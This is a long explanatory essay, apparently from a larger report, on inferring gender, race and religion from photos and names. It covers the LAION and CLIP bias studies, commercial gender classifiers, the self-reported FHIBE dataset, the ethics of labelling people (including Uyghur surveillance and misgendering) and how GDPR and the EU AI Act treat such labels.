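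The label "unclear" removes many more people from the analysis. The race classifier gave this label to over half of the figures and used it more often than the annotators did. It labelled about 28% of all figures "white", four times as many as "Black", the next largest group. In the test images, the classifier wrongly labelled white people "unclear" more often than people in other groups, so the true imbalance may be larger.

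### Tracing a model's bias to its data

Perceived labels work well for studying what a model learns from images. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, learns from pixels and captions, not from people's own descriptions of their gender. If most people would take a non-binary sailor for a man, a captioned photo of that sailor strengthens CLIP's association between sailors and people who look like men. For studying that association, "man" is a more useful label than "non-binary", even though it misstates the sailor's gender.

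Girrbach and colleagues used their labels to test how closely associations in the data match those in trained models. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" or "client", they found the images with that word in the caption that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how strongly CLIP associated the word with each gender:

association = (average match with images of women − average match with images of men) ÷ standard deviation of all the matches

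A positive number means CLIP matches the word more closely with women than with men. If the data fully determined the association in a simple way, the points for all the words would lie on a straight line. A straight line accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on which images of women and men the researchers used. The 71% figure came from LAION's own images, and the lower figures came from two separate collections.

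They also had two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, produce 100 pictures for each word. The share of women in the captioned images accounted for about 64% of the variation in how often the generated pictures showed women. This test is less independent of the labels, because one of the three models that labelled the LAION sample also labelled the generated pictures. If that model tended to label anyone in a hard hat as a man, the mistake would appear in both sets of labels. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of a larger LAION collection, which the researchers expected to be similar.

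The 60–70% figure measures how well one can predict which words a model associates with women or men, not how much of the bias the training data cause. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line added only one to three percentage points. Some of the remaining variation could come from wrong labels, and some from indirect associations, such as between two words that often appear in the same captions. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

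The labels also show which groups appear with negative captions. Among images whose captions contained one of 63 words about crime, people labelled Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as usual. Men and Black people appeared about one and a half times as often as usual, and white people appeared 22% less often. Labelling mistakes could contribute to this result. For example, if the race classifier treated military clothing as a sign that someone was Middle Eastern, it would add soldiers of other origins to that group, and captions about soldiers may mention crimes more often. People could test this by relabelling a random sample of the crime-related images.

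### Learning from another model's labels

The same approach works for names. Large models can be too expensive to run on millions of names, so Dasanaike had Gemini 3.0 Flash label about 1,200 for a few cents, then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on those labels. The small model can label a whole population on a researcher's own computer. For comparison, he also trained it on recorded data, using the race that US voters had stated and the sect listed in Lebanon's electoral register.

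| Test | Small model, untrained | Trained on Gemini's labels | Trained on recorded answers | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, Florida | 7.3% | 75.7% | 76.0% | 83.3% |
| Race, North Carolina | 18.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 71.7% |
| Sect, Lebanon | 4.5% | 53.5% | 48.5% | 76.0% |

The small model learned less about names than the rise from 7.3% to 75.7% suggests. Guessing at random among four equally common groups would score 25%, so the untrained model probably gave many answers outside the permitted categories, and part of the gain came from learning how to answer the question.

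Training on correct labels instead of Gemini's hardly improved accuracy. Across all the models and places Dasanaike tested, the choice of labels changed accuracy by only about two points on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 300 people in each US state and 200 in Lebanon, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. As with the crowd's gender labels, many of Gemini's mistakes probably concern people whom the small model would get wrong anyway. The small model also had few training examples, which may have limited its accuracy more than the label errors did.

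Overall accuracy doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in one group. In the larger Florida test, Gemini correctly labelled 88% of white voters but 73% of Asian voters. If a model were trained on Gemini's labels, its training data would include many Asian voters labelled as another group, and training can amplify systematic errors like these.

A model trained on another model's labels can be much worse than that model at measuring gaps between groups. Dasanaike tested margins of error with a simple classifier trained on a language model's labels. The classifier's estimates of racial gaps in turnout and area income were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for the language model's own labels. A researcher who trains a cheap substitute should therefore check it on the gap under study, even if the original model has already passed that check.

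Annotators' habits can pass through several models when people label photos, a vision-language model learns from the labels, and its answers train a classifier that labels millions of other people. Girrbach and colleagues warn that automatic labelling risks "codifying a specific set of societal norms at a massive scale". Each new model may look more objective than the last only because its labels are more consistent.

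### When the form has only two boxes

A classifier trained on annotators' labels can predict only the categories the annotators had, however accurate the labels are. Each photo in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, has 40 yes-or-no labels, one of which is "male". *Fairness GAN*, a 2018 paper that uses the collection, quotes a description of the annotators as 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China. A gender classifier trained on their labels can output only "male" or "not male".

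*Fairness GAN* (2018) uses another CelebA label, "attractive", as the outcome that should not depend on gender, and assumes that it records the annotators' judgement. The same 50 young people supplied both the attractiveness and gender labels, so a model that passes this test has balanced their judgements of attractiveness across groups they defined themselves. For a second experiment, the researchers labelled skin tone themselves from one photo of each of the 10,177 celebrities, and copied the label to that person's other photos. One misjudged photo would produce about 20 wrong labels on average.

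In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that annotators rarely get to question the categories they have to use. Companies and researchers in rich Western countries usually write the instructions, while most of the workers live elsewhere. The workers then apply one society's categories to people from another, and high agreement among them may show only that they understood the instructions. The argument draws on social theory and earlier studies of annotators' work, so it does not show how many gender or race labels would change if the workers chose the categories.

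By 2019, companies were selling gender classification as an online service. In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) examined ten services that analysed faces or described images, and tested five on 2,450 faces from Instagram posts in which people had stated their own gender. Mic's *Facial recognition can't classify transgender or non-binary people, study finds* reports the main results for face analysis.

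| People in the photos | Result |
|---|---|
| Cisgender men (those recorded as male at birth) | 97.6% correct |
| Cisgender women (those recorded as female at birth) | 98.4% correct |
| Transgender men | Up to 38% labelled as women |
| Non-binary, agender and genderqueer people | 100% wrong |

The 100% in the last row follows from the services having only two gender categories. Adding more photos of non-binary people to their training data would not have helped unless someone had also added a category.

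The errors for transgender men are harder to explain. The services may have learned from too few photos of them, or from photos that annotators had mislabelled, and the test could not separate these causes. CU Boulder's announcement *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019) put the error rate for transgender people at more than one in three. Mic's 38% is a maximum and covers only transgender men, so the announcement probably overstates the average. Transgender people who say on Instagram that they are transgender may also look different from those who don't.

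These figures describe products from seven years ago, and at least one large vendor has since withdrawn the feature. In June 2022 Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* that its face-analysis service would stop predicting gender, along with age, emotion, hair and make-up. New customers lost access immediately and existing customers had a year to stop using these features, according to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft restricts facial recognition tech in push for ‘responsible AI’*. In a separate statement, Microsoft said these features "purport to infer" emotions and identity. It kept the software that finds a face in a photo.

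Researchers can still build their own classifiers after a product is withdrawn, though whether they should is a separate ethical question. The LAION gender labels of 2025 still have no non-binary category. Girrbach and colleagues explain that a photo rarely shows whether someone is non-binary, that an earlier vision-language model seldom chose this label, and that FACET's annotators had used it for less than 1% of people. But the study of computer science professors found that human annotators miss most non-binary people, so FACET's low count is weak evidence that few appear in its photos. If each new dataset drops a category because the previous one rarely used it, models trained on these datasets cannot learn it.

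### Datasets in which people describe themselves

A few image collections avoid guessing personal attributes by asking the people in the photos. The most detailed is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony's AI research division released in 2025. It contains 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, all of whom agreed to take part and were paid (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). Meta's Casual Conversations v2 covers more people, 5,567, but mostly shows their heads and shoulders indoors.

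FHIBE's participants stated their pronouns, age and ancestry. The researchers asked for pronouns instead of gender because people usually share them more openly, and gender can be sensitive information, especially for minorities. The pronoun labels are self-identified, but they don't establish a person's gender, since a non-binary person may use "she". For ancestry, participants could choose several of the world regions listed in the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. Someone with a Nigerian mother and a German father can select both Africa and Europe, whereas the LAION classifier can assign only one category.

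*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) states that the project took pronouns and age "at face value" because nobody could verify them. For visible features, such as apparent skin tone or hair colour, quality checkers could add their own label if they thought a participant was wrong. A researcher who wants only self-reports should therefore check how the project collected each attribute.

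Xiang and colleagues used these labels to test models against people's own answers. When CLIP chose among 16 descriptions, it picked a gender-neutral one for 69% of the people who used "he" but only 38% of those who used "she". This suggests CLIP treats men as the default, as annotators of COCO and OpenImages seem to have done. CLIP also frequently misgendered people whose hair did not fit a gender stereotype, such as men with long hair. A test against annotators' labels could have missed these errors, because annotators who relied on the same stereotype would have made them too. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, gave the wrong pronouns about five times as often for people who used "she" as for people who used "he".

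Error rates measured on FHIBE may not apply to a particular platform's users. About 45% of the data comes from Africa and 4% from Europe, and participants had to pass a short English test. The project excluded residents of mainland China and of four US states, including California and Texas. Its photos are easier for software to analyse than typical web images because most people are close to the camera and near the centre of the frame.

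Self-reported data on this scale are expensive. Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 photos, or $10.75 each, and kept just over a third of them. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. At the same price per photo, replacing the 107.5 million LAION images that contain labelled people would cost about $1.2 billion. FHIBE's terms forbid using it to train models, except for methods that detect or reduce bias.

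Running the LAION gender classifier on FHIBE's photos could still provide a check that the LAION labels lack. It would show how often perceived gender matches people's pronouns, and whether mismatches are concentrated among people with certain hairstyles, ages or ancestries. The same test is not possible for a model that guesses religion from photos, because FHIBE does not record religion.

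## When is it wrong to infer what people have not disclosed?

The people in FHIBE's photos chose what to state about themselves, but most people whom researchers and companies label never had that choice, and some had good reasons to say nothing. Critics of inference argue that a correct label can expose someone who chose silence, that a wrong label imposes an identity, and that a government can use a stored list of a religious minority to find its members. Defenders answer that nobody can measure discrimination without labels, and that the people it harms are often missing from the data. The strength of each argument depends on what happens to the label after it is assigned.

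### What a correct label can expose

Suppose a man from a Muslim family leaves the religion field blank on a form. He may fear his neighbours' hostility to Muslims, or his parents' reaction if they learned he no longer believes. If a company then infers "Muslim" from his name and adds it to his record, he no longer controls who learns about his background.

An employer or landlord who obtains an inferred label can discriminate against the person it describes. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that discrimination remains common even where it is illegal, because individual cases are hard to prove. Governments can do more damage. The United States detains and deports people over their immigration status, and an agency that has no record of someone's status can try to infer it from their country of birth, language or contact list. Andrus and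 Villeneuve urge practitioners to consider such dangers because state agencies increasingly request companies' data.

Withholding an attribute gives people limited protection against having it inferred. If 1,000 users state their religion and a company trains a classifier on their answers, it can label another 9,000 users who did not state theirs. Andrus and Villeneuve use the term "privacy dependencies" for the way one person's privacy depends on what similar people reveal. The 1,000 users could consent only for themselves, so their consent does not justify labelling the others.

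People who fear exposure may also stop sharing information that is useful to them. Andrus and Villeneuve cite the dating app Grindr, where far fewer users shared their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms.

A company can infer an attribute for every user overnight and store the labels in a column that anyone with access can sort. Defenders can reply that the evidence, such as a name or a photo in a headscarf, is already public and that any reader could draw the same conclusion, but a reader does so about one person at a time.

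### Ethnicity recognition aimed at Uyghurs

Chinese authorities have used inferred ethnicity against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in north-western China. The state has detained Uyghurs en masse since 2016, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). IPVM, a US research firm that reviews surveillance technology, quotes a *New York Times* report that facial recognition software picked out Uyghurs by their appearance and kept searchable records of their movements. The Uyghur Human Rights Project (2023), an advocacy group, says that cameras made by the company Dahua can alert police when they detect a Uyghur, and that police across the region have used Dahua cameras to target Uyghurs for detention and arrest.

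Healy (2021) told the Uyghur Tribunal, an independent inquiry, that government tenders requiring Uyghur detection were commonplace even in parts of China outside Xinjiang. The camera maker Hikvision said in July 2022 that it had stopped supplying software that identifies ethnic minorities. The China Project reports that five months later, authorities awarded a $6 million contract for a county on the southern island of Hainan that still specified this function in Hikvision equipment.

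These contracts and tenders show that officials asked for Uyghur detection, but not how many people police arrested because of it. Other documents show only that the technology existed. For example, IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* describes a confidential Huawei report in which software from the company Megvii passed a test of its "Uyghur alert", but the report does not mention where anyone used it. The UN human rights office examined the wider system and in 2022 found surveillance in Xinjiang "highly invasive" and "likely to be discriminatory", according to IPVM's *Hikvision Pelco Cameras Pictured in CBS Feature on Xinjiang*.

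If a researcher labels social media users by religion and publishes the labels with account names, any government can download the file, including one that persecutes the people listed in it.

### What a wrong label does

Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, examined 58 papers from 1995 to 2017 that developed or tested software for recognising gender in images. About 95% treated gender as having only two categories, and 72% treated it as unchangeable. Keyes also read 12 studies, nearly all of social networks, that used such software to label people. None mentioned trans people or discussed the limits of the software's categories.

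Keyes objects mainly that people know their own gender in a way an observer cannot, so assigning it without asking takes away their authority to say who they are. It can also be dangerous in practice. Some of the papers proposed installing gender-labelling software at bathrooms or changing rooms to alert staff when someone of the "wrong" gender entered. A trans woman whom the software labelled as a man could then have to show identification, leave or face the police.

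In *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018) interviewed 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in technology, about automatic gender recognition. None could think of a way it would benefit its users. Most thought being misgendered by a machine would be worse than being misgendered by a person, some because people treat computers as objective and others because a person will at least listen to a correction. Three thought it would feel about the same, and three thought it would be easier to bear, in some cases because they would blame a badly designed machine.

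Hamidi and colleagues' interviews covered marketing, security and robots, where a person may see or feel the result of a wrong label at once. They are weaker evidence about research where the labels stay in a private file, because people who are mislabelled will probably never know. The harm is then mainly to the findings, which describe trans people as something they are not or leave them out.

Labelling how people are perceived avoids part of Keyes's objection. A researcher who records that strangers would take Andrea for a man makes no claim about Andrea's gender. But this defence holds only while everyone who uses the data remembers that the labels record perceptions. The people who captioned the COCO photos were describing what they saw, and other researchers later turned their words into gender labels.

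Wrong labels are also more common for some groups. *Gendering algorithms in social media* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 109 Twitter users, 19% of whom found that Twitter had the wrong gender on file for them. The rate was 8% for straight men, 16% for straight women and 25% for gay men, and both non-binary respondents had the wrong label. The groups were too small for the exact rates to mean much, but Twitter was bound to mislabel non-binary people because it inferred only "male" or "female".

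If Twitter mislabelled someone who had kept their gender private, they could correct the label only by disclosing their gender. Otherwise, they had to accept the error or turn off personalisation and lose part of the service.

### What nobody can measure without labels

One argument for inference is that practitioners need demographic data to test products for discrimination. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* draws on interviews with 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, most of them technology companies. Almost all described the lack of demographic data as a significant barrier to their work. Companies that collected their own data usually had users' age and gender, but few practitioners outside employment, health care and finance had direct access to data on race, so most did not test for racial bias. A practitioner at a social media company said that colleagues responded to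 every assessment by asking, "Where's race?"

Several practitioners described a fear that finding discrimination without a plan to fix it would create legal liability. A company that refuses to infer race may therefore be protecting itself as much as its users, even if it gives privacy as the reason.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, inferring the race of people whose records omitted it helped to reveal a danger to them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but local and state records often left it out. Andrus and Villeneuve report that these gaps largely obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were until both data collection and inference methods improved.

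Data on a sensitive attribute can also help identify a remedy. One health-care practitioner described a model that predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for people who spoke English as a second language. The team found that part of the problem was a lack of information about sepsis in Spanish. They would have missed this clue if the hospital records had omitted language, or if they had deleted it to make the model "neutral". Because the language was on record, the example supports having such data more than guessing it.

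Critics reply that measuring a disparity does not fix it. During the pandemic, some opponents of collecting racial data argued that, without a commitment to reduce health inequalities, people would use the figures to blame disadvantaged communities for their own illness. Andrus and Villeneuve recommend starting from what the affected communities need. They also point out that small qualitative studies can uncover unfair treatment. Such studies can show how discrimination happens, but they could not have detected the fall in Airbnb's Black–white gap to 1.4 percentage points.

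Asking people would avoid both guessing and secrecy. One practitioner quoted in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* compared giving such data to donating blood. But people often decline. A financial company's optional survey had a very low response rate, and when a social media company asked its users whether they would share more about themselves, the consensus was no. People who expect discrimination have the most reason to refuse, so inference is hardest to replace for the people a leaked label would hurt most.

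### Would better accuracy settle the dispute?

A more accurate program wrongly labels fewer people, but it also identifies more of those who wanted to stay hidden. Suppose 200 of a site's 10,000 users belong to a persecuted religious minority. An early program identifies 60% of them (120 people) and wrongly labels 5% of everyone else (490 people). Its replacement identifies 95% of them (190 people) and wrongly labels 0.5% of everyone else (49 people).

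| | Early program | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Members correctly labelled | 120 | 190 |
| Outsiders wrongly labelled | 490 | 49 |
| Precision | 20% | 79% |

The replacement falsely labels 441 fewer outsiders and exposes 70 more members. The change would help an auditor, because the measured gap would be much closer to the true one. It would also help a persecutor, who could now expect about four in five people on the list to be members.

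An inaccurate program can also harm the minority, because a government may be willing to use it anyway. Draft Chinese government guidelines from 2017 required ethnicity recognition to be only 70% accurate, according to IPVM. If that meant 70% for Uyghurs and non-Uyghurs alike, and 10 of 10,000 passers-by were Uyghurs, the program would flag 7 Uyghurs and 2,997 other people. Such labels would be useless to researchers, but police who do not mind stopping the wrong people could still act on them.

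Some researchers have added trans people to the training data for software that infers gender, and the software did recognise more trans people. Keyes argues that it still assigns gender from the outside, and calls a trans-inclusive version "a contradiction in terms". This argument would hold even if every label were right. It is strongest when a company acts on the label as though it were the person's own answer, and weaker when a researcher uses it only to estimate a total.

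Some of the people Hamidi and colleagues interviewed also worried about correct gender recognition. They feared that it could out trans people at work, or help a government track them and exclude them from public jobs, both of which would be easier with greater accuracy.

### Is it enough to publish only totals?

Some practitioners suggested that inference would raise fewer concerns about consent and dignity if companies reported only results for groups, such as the percentage of women in a dataset, which tells readers nothing about a particular user. But someone usually has to label individuals first. Andrus and Villeneuve conclude that most efforts to collect sensitive data will tie it to individuals at some point. A discrimination audit in particular has to connect each person's label to what happened to them, if only briefly.

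It then matters how long the individual labels exist and who holds them. Airbnb has an outside partner assign the labels and anonymises the data before analysis. At some US financial companies, only compliance staff can see inferred race. They test each finished model and send it back if it discriminates. This keeps the labels from the model builders but can leave them unsure what their models did wrong. An outside institution could hold the data instead, but a company that hands over the measurement may feel less responsible for fixing the problems the institution finds.

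Totals can be dangerous too if the groups are small and local. The estimates of the Muslim share of voters at Indian polling booths don't identify individuals, but a politician could use them to decide which neighbourhoods to neglect, or a mob to decide which to attack. Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing figures for larger areas, but this hides local discrimination.

### Can AI infer anything from anything?

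*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) disputes the belief that AI can infer any personal attribute from any data, such as religion from electricity use or mouse clicks. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this belief "everything from everything". If it were true, there would be little point in protecting a category of data called "religion", and they call giving up on protected categories for this reason "privacy nihilism". They argue that many impressive claims about inference rest on "conceptual overfitting", forcing a complex idea to fit data that represent it badly or have nothing to do with it.

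They trace the problem through three stages of building a model. In the first, developers collect whatever data are easy to get. To predict political views, for example, developers may gather the likes and friend counts of people who state a party on their profiles, without explaining why those data should reveal anyone's politics.

The developers then need labels as ground truth. In one widely cited study, researchers used a questionnaire to sort crowd workers into depressed and healthy, then trained a model to tell the two groups apart by the colours in their social media photos. A doctor diagnosing depression would also interview the patient and consider their medical history. Sometimes the label is a guess based on another guess, as when a program infers a type of movement from a phone's motion sensor and then an emotion from the movement.

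Finally, the developers report an accuracy score, which measures how well the model reproduces the labels but not whether the labels capture the idea they stand for. Engelmann and Nissenbaum ask whether a model that predicts Democrat or Republican from a face with 72% accuracy should count as working, and admit they cannot say how high a score would be enough.

Inferences about undisclosed attributes can be very good or nearly worthless, depending on the attribute and the evidence. Students who tried to recognise Mormons from cropped photos of faces did little better than chance, whereas most Muslims in northern India could be identified from their names.

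But a prediction can do harm even if it misrepresents the concept it is meant to measure. A name cannot show whether a man believes in God, but someone who attacks him for being Muslim is unlikely to care. The charge of conceptual overfitting is also weaker where an official record defines the category, as Lebanon's register of sects does, because a prediction that matches the register reveals a real fact about the voter. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI's ability to infer private facts from public ones seriously weakens rules that protect only certain types of data.

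Their alternative is contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory, which defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. To judge a flow, we need to know who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what type it is, and on what conditions it is shared, such as with consent or in confidence. The flow is legitimate if it serves the purposes and values of its setting. A patient might tell a hospital her religion so that it can provide suitable food. If the hospital then told her employer, the type of information would be the same, but the recipient and purpose would be different.

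### Four uses of one label

The same reasoning applies to inferred labels. Suppose a program labels some users "Muslim" based on their names. The table compares how four uses of that label would typically work.

| | Discrimination audit | Research on group shares | Advertising | State screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Muslim users, if the company acts on the result | Researchers and the public; Muslims only indirectly | The platform and advertisers; users who like the advertisements | The authorities |
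| Who consented? | Usually nobody, though a company can offer an opt-out | Usually nobody | Users who accepted the terms, often without knowing about the label | Nobody |
| Are the labels kept? | Only until the analysis is done, if the auditor deletes them | Only until the count is done, unless the researcher publishes them | As long as they help to sell advertising | Often, along with records of people's movements |
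| Who can see them? | A small team or an outside partner | The researchers, or anyone if they publish the labels | The platform's staff and sometimes the user; advertisers can target the group | Police and other officials |

Inferring an undisclosed attribute is easiest to justify in an audit, because the people labelled stand to gain and nobody needs to keep the labels. But they gain only if the company acts on the results. If it finds a gap between Muslim users and others but doesn't address it, it has risked the Muslim users' privacy without benefiting them. An external auditor interviewed for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* suggested requiring companies to make enforceable public commitments to use such data only to combat discrimination.

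Estimating what share of people belong to a group puts them at little risk if the researcher deletes the individual labels after counting. The benefit to them is uncertain, since the same estimate could help a charity plan services for them or a political party campaign against them. A researcher should be able to explain why the question is worth asking, and has little excuse for publishing a list of names.

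Advertisers have a weaker case for inferring sensitive attributes because they often don't need them. Keyes recommends that designers look directly for whatever they were using gender to approximate. A shop that sells football boots, for example, can advertise to people who follow football without guessing which of them are men. Auditors have no such substitute because they are trying to measure the difference between groups. Many users also object. Andrus and Villeneuve cite a survey in which most Facebook users were uncomfortable with sensitive attributes determining what the site showed them.

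Inferring gender can harm people even when it is meant to benefit them. For International Women's Day in 2019, some ticket machines in Berlin used facial recognition to give women a discount, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*. A woman whom the machine classified as a man would have had to pay more or argue about her gender at a railway station. A button marked "I am a woman" would have avoided this, although some men would have pressed it to get the discount.

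State screening is the hardest to defend. People cannot refuse it by closing an account, they may never learn that the state has labelled them, and the officials who see the label can arrest them. An agency could use labels to audit its own officers for discrimination, but the audit would not require knowing who was walking past a camera.

Labels made for one purpose can also be used for another. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN, a program trained on prisoners' criminal histories and demographic data, to estimate their risk of reoffending and guide rehabilitation. In March 2020 officials told federal prisons to use it to help decide which inmates to send home during the pandemic, which its developers had not planned for. Some of the practitioners interviewed about demographic data doubted that their own organisations would prevent it from being used for other purposes. Deleting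 the labels is safer than promising not to misuse them, because the company can then no longer hand them over.

### The people who assign the labels

Annotators have to classify strangers who never asked to be classified, and they rarely decide how to do it. Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe companies that give workers a fixed list of races, with "Ambiguous" as the last option, and tell them to choose one for each face. If workers disagree, a manager may retrain those whose answers differ from the others', and a majority vote then settles any remaining disagreement. An annotator who keeps doubting whether a face can show someone's race may therefore seem to be doing the job badly.

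Practitioners face a similar dilemma. One was studying whether users treated each other differently by race. Perceived labels were the right measure for this, but the practitioner still asked, "should I go around guessing everybody's races?" Annotators can label more honestly if they are allowed to answer "no impression," but the people in the photos still have no say.

Annotators often cannot tell whether they are helping an audit or a surveillance company, because the photos and instructions could be the same for both. Airbnb's labellers do not know where their photos come from, which makes guests harder to identify but also prevents the labellers from judging the project. An employer could tell them the purpose without naming the client, say whether anyone will keep the labels, and let them decline the work without losing pay. Even then, one worker's refusal would seldom stop a project.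 A technologist whom Hamidi and colleagues interviewed thought that gender recognition was harmful and did not work, but expected that "there will always be someone willing to deploy it".

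## What does the law allow?

A regulator or a court can stop a labelling project. Suppose a team wants to know whether a social network's recommendation program shows posts by Muslims and by women to fewer people. The team has no record of users' religion or gender, so it plans to label both from names and profile photos, compare the groups and then delete the labels. Whether this is legal depends on where the users live, whether the team works for the network, and whether it uses names or faces. In the EU, the religion labels are much harder to justify than the gender labels.

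### A guessed religion is sensitive data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the processing of certain "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. Bräutigam's *What is in a name?* quotes the list in Article 9, which covers data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The list also includes genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. A user who ticks "Muslim" on a form clearly provides such data, but for years it was less clear whether guessing "Muslim" from a name also counted as processing it.

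Lithuania required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. In *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that publishing such names counts as processing special-category data.

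Article 9 covers inferred religion more clearly than inferred sexual orientation, which was the issue before the Court. It refers to data "revealing" religious beliefs but data "concerning" sexual orientation. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had observed that "revealing" fits indirect deductions, while "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The Court refused to treat the two words differently and read both broadly. Even if it had read "concerning" more narrowly, a program that infers from the name "Muhammad" that someone is Muslim would still be processing data that reveal religion.

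The rule applies even if the team's labels are only guesses. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), a press release, summarises a ruling that customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data. Some people buy medicine for others, but a probable link to a person's health is enough. Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, a law firm's commentary, adds that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. It therefore also protects a non-Muslim whom the team wrongly labels "Muslim".

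The rulings are harder to apply to a company that only stores names. Someone could guess a religion from almost any customer list, and neither ruling settles whether every such list needs an exception under Article 9. This uncertainty does not apply to the team, because it explicitly records religion in its data.

It therefore needs one of the exceptions. The first is explicit consent, but a team that can ask users for consent can also ask them their religion directly. Another covers data that people have "manifestly made public". A biography that reads "proud Muslim" probably qualifies, but a surname inherited from a Muslim grandfather does not. A third covers scientific research, but only under EU or national law that includes safeguards, so what a university may do can vary by country. A fourth covers substantial public interest, which also needs a basis in law. Since July 2026, the EU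 has provided that basis for many more projects that look for bias in AI.

### Why gender is different

Article 9 of the GDPR does not list gender, and neither did the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. The list is meant for data whose processing poses especially serious risks to people's rights. Lawmakers seem not to have considered gender data that risky, perhaps because so many ordinary records contain it. Equality law separately prohibits sex discrimination.

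The team can therefore label gender on an ordinary legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on users. It must still collect no more data than it needs, inform users unless this would take disproportionate effort, and keep the labels accurate. The label "perceived as a man from the profile photo" may be accurate even where "man" is wrong, so documenting what each label means helps with legal compliance as well as with the research.

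Some gender labels could still fall under Article 9 indirectly. For example, a label that marks someone as transgender may reveal medical treatment, which would make the label health data.

### Reading religion from a face

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned some uses of biometric data since February 2025. Article 5(1)(g) forbids AI systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their religious or philosophical beliefs, race, political opinions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets the ban, and the table applies that interpretation to the team's options.

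| What the team might do | Does the ban apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Have a program infer religion from names | No | A name is not biometric data |
| Have a program infer religion from facial features | Yes, unless an exception applies | Religion is on the list, and facial features are biometric data |
| Have a program infer religion from a scarf or a cross | No | The guidelines exclude clothes and accessories |
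| Have a program infer gender from faces | No | Gender is not on the list |
| Have a person guess religion from faces | No | A human annotator is not an AI system |

The GDPR applies to all five. The third option is also risky in practice, because a model that answers questions about a whole photo may use the face as well as the scarf, and the team could not easily prove that it used only the scarf. The guidelines list tattoos among the evidence a system may not use to infer religion, so the law could treat a tattooed cross differently from a cross on a necklace.

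Publishing only totals would not exempt the team from the ban. The guidelines classify software that counts people by age, gender or ethnicity as individual categorisation if it estimates those attributes from each person's body. They do not support the view that such software is permitted, although the Future of Privacy Forum's commentary on them, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, can be read that way.

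The ban has an exception for labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images". According to the Commission, people may need to label images by protected attributes to check that training data represent all groups equally. One of its examples is labelling meant to stop a hiring algorithm from disadvantaging an ethnic group. The team's purpose is similar, but the team would have to show that it acquired the photos lawfully, which could be difficult if it had scraped them. Labelling a separate file of photos would also be safer than attaching "Muslim" to live accounts, which looks more like categorising users than labelling a dataset.

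The AI Act might not cover a university's work, because it exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A classifier that researchers built for their own study could qualify for this exemption, but a commercial model that they rent probably would not, since its developer made it for other purposes.

The AI Act's ban has no exception for consent, so it might still forbid labelling a user's religion from their face even if the user has consented under the GDPR. The Commission treats the ban as a further restriction on what the GDPR allows. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the AI Act is not supposed to affect the GDPR, and asks for guidance on how the two laws interact.

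### Permission to look for bias

The AI Act also permits some processing of sensitive data, and this permission has recently become much wider. Article 10(5) originally let providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, process special-category data to detect and correct bias. A network's recommendation program would not normally be high-risk, so the team could not have relied on the original version.

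The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and inserted a new Article 4a. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Providers of high-risk systems keep their permission. Organisations that use high-risk systems now have it too, as do providers and users of all other AI systems and models. The stated reason is that harmful bias can also arise in those systems or from how an organisation uses them. A team inside the network can now process religion labels to test the recommendation program, if it meets these conditions.

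| Condition in Article 4a | What it would mean for the team |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Explain why a voluntary survey, for example, would not be enough |
| Limits on re-use, strong security and pseudonymisation | Replace account names with codes and block other uses of the labels |
| Controlled and documented access | Let only authorised staff see the labels, and log when they do |
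| No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | Do the labelling and analysis in-house |
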